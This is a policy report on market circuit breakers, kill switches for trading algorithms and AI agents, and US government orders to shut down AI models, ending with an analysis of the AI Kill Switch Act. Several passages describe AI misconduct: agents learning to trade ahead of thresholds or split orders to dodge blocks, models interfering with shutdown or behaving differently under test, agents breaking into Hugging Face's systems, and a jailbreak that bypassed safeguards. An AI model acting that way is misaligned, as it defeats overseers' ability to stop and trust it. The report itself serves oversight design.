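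Deng had a point about the cause, because investors were also worried that large shareholders would sell heavily once restrictions on them expired on 8 January. But the thresholds were badly chosen whatever started the selling. Analysts told Fortune that they were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market until the next day, whereas the first two US thresholds were six points apart. Anyone who might need cash that afternoon therefore had good reason to sell in the first minute.

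### The magnet effect

The best-developed explanation of why a threshold might pull prices towards it is a model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing. The first three set it out in the 2017 paper, and all four published the final version in 2024.

The model has two investors and one stock, and the investors disagree about how fast the stock's payoff will grow. The optimist borrows to hold more of the stock. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by each investor's wealth. If the optimist holds 80% of the wealth and values the stock at $100, and the pessimist values it at $90, the price is $98.

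When the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day. An investor who holds stock with borrowed money could then be ruined, because they can't sell if bad news arrives. The optimist therefore won't hold any stock with borrowed money when the market closes, so the pessimist must be willing to hold the shares instead. At closure, the price must equal the pessimist's valuation of $90, however little wealth the pessimist has.

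The optimist knows this and starts selling as the price nears the threshold. That selling pushes the price closer to the threshold and makes prices swing more. Oddly, the effect is stronger when pessimists are few. In the example, the price drops from $98 to $90, but it would drop only from $92 to $90 if the pessimist held 80% of the wealth.

Under the model, a regulator who relies on data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how many days the market will reach the threshold, because the breaker itself adds to the number of such days. The regulator is then likely to set the limit too tight. The breaker reduces the largest daily price ranges in the model but makes medium-sized ones more common.

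The 2017 model assumes a market with no faults that a halt could repair. Chen and colleagues chose this assumption to isolate a breaker's harmful effects, so their results cannot show that a breaker does more harm than good in a real panic. The model's breaker also closes the market for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt traps investors for much less time, so the pull towards it should be weaker.

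#### Evidence from markets

The researchers tested the model on E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article by Vereckey from the MIT Sloan business school, reported that as the market moved closer to a breaker, volatility and trading volume rose and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. This fits the model, but a market near a breaker has always had a large fall, and markets become more volatile after large falls even where no breaker exists. The 7% and 13% US thresholds stop applying at 3:25 p.m., so a sharper test would compare similar falls just before and just after that time.

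Studies of China's four days mostly support the magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small sample of stocks that reached their individual daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the breaker delayed price adjustment and increased volatility and speculation.

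The largest study on the other side covers China's limits on single stocks, which stop most shares from moving more than 10% in a day. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, used every A-share trade record from 2000 to 2011 to estimate whether trades became more likely to move the price towards its limit as the limit came closer. They found that trades became less likely to do so, and that this cooling-off effect was stronger for falling prices than for rising ones.

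That result doesn't carry over easily to a market-wide halt. A stock at its 10% limit can still trade at that price, and its owner can raise cash by selling something else, but a market-wide halt removes both options. Wan and colleagues also studied only days on which a stock reached its limit, so they could not show whether the limit made the stock more likely to reach it.

The evidence suggests that the strength of the magnet effect depends on how the halt is designed. The effect is probably strong when prices can reach the threshold on an ordinary bad day and crossing it locks investors in for hours, as at China's 7% threshold. It may be negligible when the threshold is distant and the pause is short.

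### What to measure instead

According to Vereckey, Chen recommends setting wider limits in markets that normally move more, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Chen found no obvious signs of dysfunction as the US market approached its halts in March 2020, and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. If he is right, those four halts were false alarms, although they did little harm. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a similar recommendation based on a mathematical model in which a halt triggered by the level of volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

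Thresholds must also match the speed of the fall they are meant to catch. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market of 1,000 traders in which mistaken orders pushed down a stock with a fair value of 10,000. Without limits, it fell by about 2,050. A breaker set to fire on a move of 100 within 10,000 time steps held the average fall to 315. One set to fire on a move of 500 within 1,000 steps did nothing, because the crash was only about a tenth as fast as that rule required. They also require the limit to be wider than the stock's normal movement over the same period, or it would fire on ordinary days. An exchange can meet both conditions with several limits, each for a different timescale. The simulation covers only mistaken orders in one stock, so it doesn't show how well the rule works when the selling has a real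 cause.

### Triggers for AI agents

Existing triggers may miss a crash that AI agents cause. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a stock position to manage and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. The researchers then put hundreds of agents that decided the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, but the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never began in 300 headline runs. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order within the same decision cycle, so the selling may have ended before the price had spent 15 seconds at the edge of its permitted range, which the pause requires.

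Controls inside each agent's software prevented the crash. One automatically froze the agent's orders and another capped its losses, both without waiting for the language model. Speed matters because one widely used design, TradingAgents, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. A fast freeze will also stop some agents from acting on genuine news, so the harm from false alarms still matters.

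#### Steps instead of a single halt

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed graduated circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. Software would watch for signs such as a jump in how often agents transact, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The mildest response would raise transaction fees or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Every halt would start an investigation, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

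These steps make sense given the harm a false alarm would do at each one. Slowing one group of agents for ten minutes does little harm if nothing is wrong, so weak evidence is enough. A full pause needs much stronger evidence because it stops useful work everywhere. But the proposal gives no numbers for any of the steps, and the false-alarm rate is a guess because nobody has a long record of agent economies showing how often each sign appears on an ordinary day. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which activity is essential.

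Such a scheme also needs an operator who can see and reach all the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on open infrastructure with no central authority. On open infrastructure, no single body can set a trigger for all the agents.

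#### Withdrawing an agent's authority

A trigger can also limit what a single agent may do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent keeps its authority only while conditions resemble those it was tested in. If volatility leaves the tested range, the agent's limits tighten, even though the agent has not changed. It might go from trading on its own to trading smaller positions, then to needing human approval for each trade, then to only making recommendations. New evidence can restore its authority later.

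The scheme also deals with orders already on their way. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the system approved an order under version 41 and version 42 has since tightened the limits, a gateway rejects the order before it reaches the broker. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker in a set of trading scenarios, so the results show only that the software follows its rules.

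This trigger has few drawbacks for a single firm, but it could be dangerous if many firms adopt it. Firms that test their agents on the same historical data will have similar ranges, so their agents will all lose authority in the same minute, removing buyers from the market as firms' own trading pauses did in May 2010. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking firms to stagger their limits, or by letting agents that lose authority leave their existing offers to buy in place.

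#### Agents that learn the threshold

Agents can trade ahead of a threshold without intending to cheat. In Chen and colleagues' model, the optimist sells early to avoid being trapped. An agent that learns from profit and loss could pick up the same habit, because agents that sold before a halt would have lost less than those that waited. An agent built on a language model may not need that experience, since US exchanges publish their thresholds. If many agents did this, they would strengthen the magnet effect. This is an inference from Chen and colleagues' model, and researchers have not yet measured it in a live market.

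An attacker could bet that a price will fall, then use a fake headline to push it past the threshold and trigger the halt.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring and oversight from the agents to prevent gaming. Secrecy works best for triggers that rarely fire, because an observant agent can narrow down the threshold over time. If the market falls 5% without a halt, the agent learns that the threshold is a larger fall, and when a halt occurs, it learns that the threshold is no larger than the fall at that moment. Secrecy also deprives honest traders of the predictability of a known, fixed threshold. An exchange could instead publish a range and draw the exact threshold at random each day, so that nobody would know exactly when to sell to get ahead of a halt. Traders might then start selling at the top of the range, which would weaken the pull at any one price but spread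 it over more prices.

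## Kill switches for trading algorithms and AI agents

When one firm's software causes trouble, a kill switch can cancel the firm's orders or cut off its access while everyone else keeps trading. The best-known argument for having one is the case of Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker that could not stop its own program for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the original. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

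The New York Stock Exchange was launching a new service for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. To turn on the new code, Knight reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so a server that still had only the old code would start Power Peg instead.

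Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

Power Peg also no longer stopped when a customer order was complete. It had originally counted the shares traded for each order so that it could stop, but in 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When the eighth server received orders for the new service on 1 August, it sent out small orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares had already traded. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million on them.

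#### Why staff could not halt it

Knight had some warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning.

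The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible. SMARS had a control on the price of its orders but not on their number, and the price control did not cover these 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening.

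Knight could have disconnected SMARS without knowing what was wrong with it. But it had no procedure for doing so and had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to take a faulty system off the market. The staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The reused setting then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

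Disconnecting SMARS needlessly would have cost Knight some business, since the program handled about 1% of US share trading. Leaving it connected cost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a modest chance of a serious fault justified a stop. Still, a technician who expects to be blamed for a needless outage will be tempted to look for the cause first, unless they already have the authority to disconnect the program.

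Knight already had the technology for an automatic stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when they passed a loss limit. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when one desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill to produce live quotes on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders.

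### What firms and exchanges must be able to stop

The US market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the broker or a customer. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

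The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch. The regulator treated Knight's lack of any procedure for handling such an incident as a breach of the firm's general duty to manage the risks of its market access. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times as large, so brokers already had a strong financial reason to install a stop, but Knight had not installed one.

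EU law is more explicit. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for each order. The firm must monitor its algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. At its average pace, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds.

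A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to have a kill function of their own. A venue can use it when a firm asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains orders duplicated by mistake, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. The UK carried both regulations over when it left the EU.

An effective kill switch has to block new orders as well as cancel unfilled ones. Cancelling unfilled orders once would not have saved Knight, because the faulty servers would have kept sending more. Venues therefore need the power to suspend a firm's access.

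Someone also has to notice the fault in time. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm that was to sell it over the day. The trader's cancellation stopped the algorithm, but it had already sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount.

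### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch stops new trades but does not close positions that are already open. If Knight had disconnected SMARS after one minute, it would still have held roughly $150 million of unwanted positions, assuming it had built them up at the average pace. Closing them would probably have meant a loss of about $10 million, if they had lost value in the same proportion as the full set of positions did.

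Knight's position was riskier than its net size suggested. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion, so a 1% fall in every share price would have lost it only about $3.5 million overall. But it owned and had shorted different companies' shares, and its own trades had distorted their prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. To close the position, Knight had to trade the opposite way in the same stocks, without the demand or supply its own orders had provided that morning.

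A kill switch can also leave a firm exposed to a risk that its program was removing. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares from a customer, and its program starts selling index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone presses the switch when the program has sold $20 million of futures, the firm is left with $30 million unprotected, and a 2% fall costs it $600,000. Cancelling everything at once is therefore better suited to a program that is out of control. If a program is only behaving oddly, staff could instead block new purchases and let the protective sales finish.

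When a kill switch cuts off a firm, other traders lose its offers to buy and sell. Cutting off SMARS, Knight Capital's order router, would have removed about 1% of US share trading, while cutting off all of Knight would have removed about 10%. A separate switch for each program, which the EU's rule on tracing orders makes possible, does much less damage than one for the whole firm.

### From one firm to a class of agents

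The fault at Knight was in its own software, so disconnecting that one firm would have ended it. A failure of AI agents may not be confined to one firm, since many firms can build agents on the same few language models. For AI that banks and insurers use in their own decisions, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 relied on each firm's controls and the supervision of individual firms. By June 2026, Breeden was asking whether that was enough. She said the question had broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together.

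In her speech, she raised the possibility of guardrails like "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She posed this as a question for research, and the Bank has not proposed a rule. Her research questions also included whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

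Andrew Bailey's intervention in September was about AI models in general, and the phrase "kill switch" came from Popowicz's headline. In the passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026), the governor worried that models that improve themselves could form a closed loop in which each "progressively governs itself". He wanted rigorous testing before and after release to make sure that people could intervene effectively. He thought formal regulation might come later but was the wrong place to start. This is a weaker demand than giving regulators a switch, and it falls mainly on the companies that build models, which governments can also reach through direct orders.

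Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, examined in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) how trading firms' and other companies' use of AI models might endanger financial stability. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at the time. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported that if the Bank did find a problem, it would tend to talk to the firms first and then to regulators. That order makes sense for a risk that builds over months but would be far too slow for a crash that is over in 20 minutes.

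By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of orders that other traders rely on, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). This warning was about what agents could do, so it is compatible with the earlier statement, which was about the present. Business Quarter reported that the committee as a whole wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority.

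#### What Project Logos is testing

The Bank of England's main experiment on trading agents is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the BIS Innovation Hub. The Bank told MPs in April that it was studying how AI agents affect trading and would focus on herding, where many traders make the same trade at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was responding to the Treasury Committee, which had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

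The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market, now being built, in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are agents based on large language models. Researchers will give both kinds the same conditions and compare how they divide their money among assets. The researchers want to know how the language-model agents interpret news and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

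The comparison with fixed rules is the useful part of the design because simple programs also herd, as stop-loss orders do. A crash in a market full of AI agents would therefore not by itself show that the AI was to blame. If the two groups behave alike, regulators could probably rely on existing halts. If the language-model agents herd more, researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as the model or the agents' instructions, to see which matters.

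The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, with no findings, and the Bank was still working on it in late November. Even good results will leave gaps, because the project studies how managers allocate portfolios, which is slower than the high-frequency trading that drained liquidity from the market in May 2010. It also doesn't directly test a stop, though Breeden hopes the simulations can be used to explore one.

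### Stopping an AI that services depend on

A long-standing worry about switching off software is that something important depends on it. UK financial firms are becoming more dependent on AI, and more of it comes from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to DIGIT, though the two surveys had different respondents. In the latest survey, 81% of firms relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. If a regulator stopped a widely used model, many banks could lose fraud checks, customer service and coding tools along with any trading agents.

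The problem is much smaller if the stop only restricts what an agent may do. An exchange can refuse an agent's orders without affecting the same model's work on fraud. Very few UK firms have agents that trade or make payments, so firms could build separate controls now at little cost. That will be harder once a trading desk has dismissed the people and retired the programs that used to do the work.

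Firms also need a fallback that they have run recently, with current data and with its limits in place. Keeping an old system on the server is not enough. Knight Capital had not tested its old Power Peg program for years, and when it removed its new code, Power Peg started running on more servers. A bank could have a simple rules-based program take over from its agent for an hour each month, and count the test as a failure if staff have to improvise.

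Many firms don't seem ready for that. In the UK survey, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had a company-wide AI policy, but DIGIT reported that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring and about half reviewed their systems periodically. A firm that doesn't monitor an agent will find out that it needs the fallback only after it loses money or someone calls to report a problem.

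### Faults that belong to no single agent

Sometimes there is no faulty agent for a kill switch to target. If 40 firms' agents each sell $50 million of the same shares in response to the same news, together they try to sell $2 billion at once, even though none has malfunctioned. Disconnecting one agent removes only a fortieth of the selling. Disconnecting all of them stops the selling but also removes any offers to buy they were making. The Bank of England said in its November stability report that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and the interactions among groups of them.

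Graduated steps, like those Tomašev and colleagues proposed for markets of AI agents, suit this case better than a single switch. For trading agents, the steps could be as follows.

| Step | What agents can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the value each agent may trade per minute | Trade normally, but slowly | Also delays reactions to real news |
| Allow only trades that shrink existing positions | Sell what they own, buy back what they have sold short | May concentrate selling if most agents own the same shares |
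| Block new orders but keep existing offers | Trade through offers already posted | Old offers may be badly priced |
| Cancel everything and block access | Nothing | Removes their offers and leaves their positions open |

If each of the 40 agents in the example were capped at $1 million a minute, together they could sell at most $40 million a minute and would need at least 50 minutes to finish. That gives other buyers time to arrive and officials time to decide whether anything is wrong. The cap should be a fixed amount rather than a share of trading volume, the flawed method that the mutual fund's program used in May 2010.

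Venues can apply any of these steps to AI agents alone only if they can recognise the agents' orders. EU rules already require firms to mark orders generated by algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but that label doesn't show which language model, if any, the algorithm runs on. An exchange that wanted to stop every agent built on one faulty model would need firms to add the model to the label and update it whenever they switched suppliers. Otherwise it would have to stop all algorithms, which in today's markets would come close to stopping trading.

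### Stops that hold up payments

Unlike interrupting a trading program, which costs its owner money, interrupting a payment can hurt someone with no part in the dispute. Suppose an agent manages a bank's cash and is due to release £200 million at noon to a second bank, which will use it to pay £150 million to a third. If the agent stops at 11:55 and nobody takes over its queue, the second bank has to find the money elsewhere or pay late, though neither it nor the third bank has done anything wrong.

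The bank can avoid this by revoking the agent's authority while keeping the bank's payment queue open. Staff or a simple program then release payments already due, in an order fixed beforehand, while the agent can start nothing new. If the bank can't operate the queue, another institution would have to. Breeden discussed such arrangements for cyberattacks and compared them with the protections for when a bank fails financially, such as deposit insurance, which keeps customers' money available. She asked whether operational failures need an equivalent.

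Banks and payment networks can stop consumers' AI agents from spending ordinary money, because an agent needs a bank or card network to accept its payments. They can refuse a payment regardless of which company built the agent or which country its server is in. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of how AI may change retail finance, recounts the reviewer's mother asking him about AI, "you cannot switch it off, can you?" Nobody can switch off AI in general, but a bank can stop it from moving money out of an account.

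Some AI agents come from technology firms that financial regulators don't directly supervise. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA was most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and begin moving money, borrowing or investing at speed and scale. The FCA warned that some products may need authorisation from the start, and that others could come under its rules as they develop. Until then, the customer's bank may be the only regulated firm able to stop these agents.

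Cutting payment access has limits too. An agent that controls its own crypto-assets can pay without a bank, and a bank that refuses payments from one suspect agent may also block a customer's rent. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee considered liability and compensation unresolved when automated transactions go wrong. The same uncertainty would apply when a false alarm blocks a legitimate payment. A small allowance for essential payments, such as rent and energy bills to payees the customer has used before, would reduce the harm from false alarms while leaving a fraudulent agent little to steal.

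### Agents that adapt to the switch

An agent that learns from results may learn to avoid being disconnected. If orders above $2 million trigger a block, an agent rewarded for completing trades could learn to place orders of $1.9 million or spread a large position over ten accounts. Firms can adapt similarly by trading through several brokers, each of which sees only part of the total.

The remedy for split positions is to measure them together. The US market access rule already requires brokers to limit each customer's total exposure through them, as well as their own total exposure. Knight's position limits didn't count orders it had sent but not yet completed, so even a working limit could have let too much through. Exposure spread over several brokers is harder to add up, and only an exchange, a clearing house (which guarantees completed trades) or a regulator is likely to see most of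 it.

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent may ignore an instruction to stop, but an exchange can still reject its orders and a bank can revoke its credentials. These external controls also protect against ordinary bugs, since a fault that makes an agent trade wildly may also prevent it from processing the instruction.

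Testing a kill switch is harder than building one. Bailey wants tests both before and after release, but Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent's stopping on command in a laboratory may therefore be weak evidence that it will stop in the market. A better test is to cut off a live agent's access without warning when trading is light, and check that no further orders reach the market, that staff know what positions remain and that the fallback takes over. Each test would lose the firm a little business, but it would also show whether the people on duty know they are allowed to disconnect the system, which nothing had shown at Knight before 1 August 2012.

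## Government orders to shut down AI models

A kill switch at a trading firm or an exchange cuts off one firm's software. A government can order the company that makes an AI model to stop supplying it, which cuts off every bank, retailer and power company that uses the model. If 30 banks screen payments with the same model, one order stops all 30 screening systems at once, including those that were working well.

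An order that shuts down a model at every bank using it is useful when the fault lies in the model itself, because no single bank could repair it and officials would not have to find and contact every user. But a false alarm costs more when more banks are affected. Suppose a needless order costs each bank £1 million, and a justified one prevents £30 million of harm in total. If 30 banks use the model, the order is worth giving when the chance of a real emergency is above 50%. If 300 banks use it and the harm to prevent is the same, the chance has to be above about 91%.

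### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The clearest case so far of a government ordering AI models to be shut down did not involve markets. On 9 June 2026, the US company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable AI model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

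Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Export controls usually limit what firms may sell abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this one suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

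The law professor Oren Perez reports in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration said it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards.

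Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over flaws of this size would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

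These tests come from the company that was losing business. If they are right, the order prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The best argument for the order is that researchers found the bypass within three days of the release. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so officials could reasonably have feared that a broader bypass would follow. A false alarm is more likely on the published evidence, but the government has published nothing to counter the company's tests.

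Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, while more than 100 security experts called for a reversal, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

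Anthropic noted that governments have no common standard for when a jailbreak calls for action, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. The score would help officials only if someone other than the model's developer could check it.

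### What happened to firms that used the models

Evidence of harm to businesses is thin. MarketScale, a trade site, wrote that customers in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost, without warning, tools built into their daily operations. The small firm RAXXO Studios described a milder outcome in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that it moved its automated work to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

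A shutdown order could probably do more damage to economic systems than this episode did. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few firms can have retired the systems it replaced. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, concluded that a firm's system design determines whether a model's withdrawal causes an outage or only a switch to another model. Falling back on a second model from the same developer protected against the June order, but it would not protect against an order covering everything that developer sells.

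If a US order cuts off a model that British banks use, the Bank of England can neither reverse the order nor appeal against it. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might switch to domestic models, though it thought Europe had no real alternative. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. With such controls, American firms could keep using a model under a similar order, but foreign banks would still lose access.

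The government also used informal pressure that month. OpenAI, another US developer, delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest after a government request, according to Perez. An executive order on AI security from early June had expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. Officials had held back one company's models with a trade control and another's with a request, without a law written for the purpose.

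### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would create such a law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and his first example, quoted by the trade site CFO Dive, was "executing financial transactions". The details below come from the sponsor's text of 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

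The bill covers companies that run an AI system and offer other people access to it, if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. A bank that uses a model only for its own trading is not covered, so an order would go to the model's developer, and the bank would learn of it as the developer's customer.

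Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. For economic systems, the ability to suspend one pattern of use is the most useful, because a developer could block AI agents' payment instructions without interrupting banks' fraud checks.

#### What counts as an incident

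The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
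- People lose control of the system, which pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Events during structured testing don't count, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, because it began inside a test and then spread to the open internet. It also would not have been obvious who should receive an order. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

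A market crash fits the definition poorly because the damage clause requires unintended conduct, and in a joint sell-off each agent may be doing what its owner intended.

#### Who gives the order, and when

The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before ordering a company to act. The Secretary would work through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill gives no formal role to the Treasury or any financial regulator.

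Some covered incidents, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, could occur before any damage, but economic harm is covered only once the loss reaches $100 million. The flash crash of May 2010 was over within half an hour, probably less time than three departments would need to consult one another. The power is better suited to a fault that lasts for days, such as an agent that keeps draining accounts.

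Before an incident, the bill relies on rules written by the Secretary, who would have to consider requiring graduated measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one ability, suspend it or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

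Both duties apply to writing rules. An emergency order need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and no clause requires the Secretary, when issuing one, to weigh what else it would stop. An official could comply with the bill and still take down the fraud checks at every bank that uses the model. Extending the duty to emergency orders would be a small change, and a financial regulator could supply the missing information if the Secretary had to ask for it.

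#### Penalties and appeals

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its operating records. It would also have to notify users of how the order affected them and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the bill's emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for violating other parts. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue, so it might find it cheaper to pay and keep its system running while it contested the order.

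A company could ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a lack of response would count as a refusal. A needless shutdown could therefore last a week before the company got its first answer. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restoring the model.

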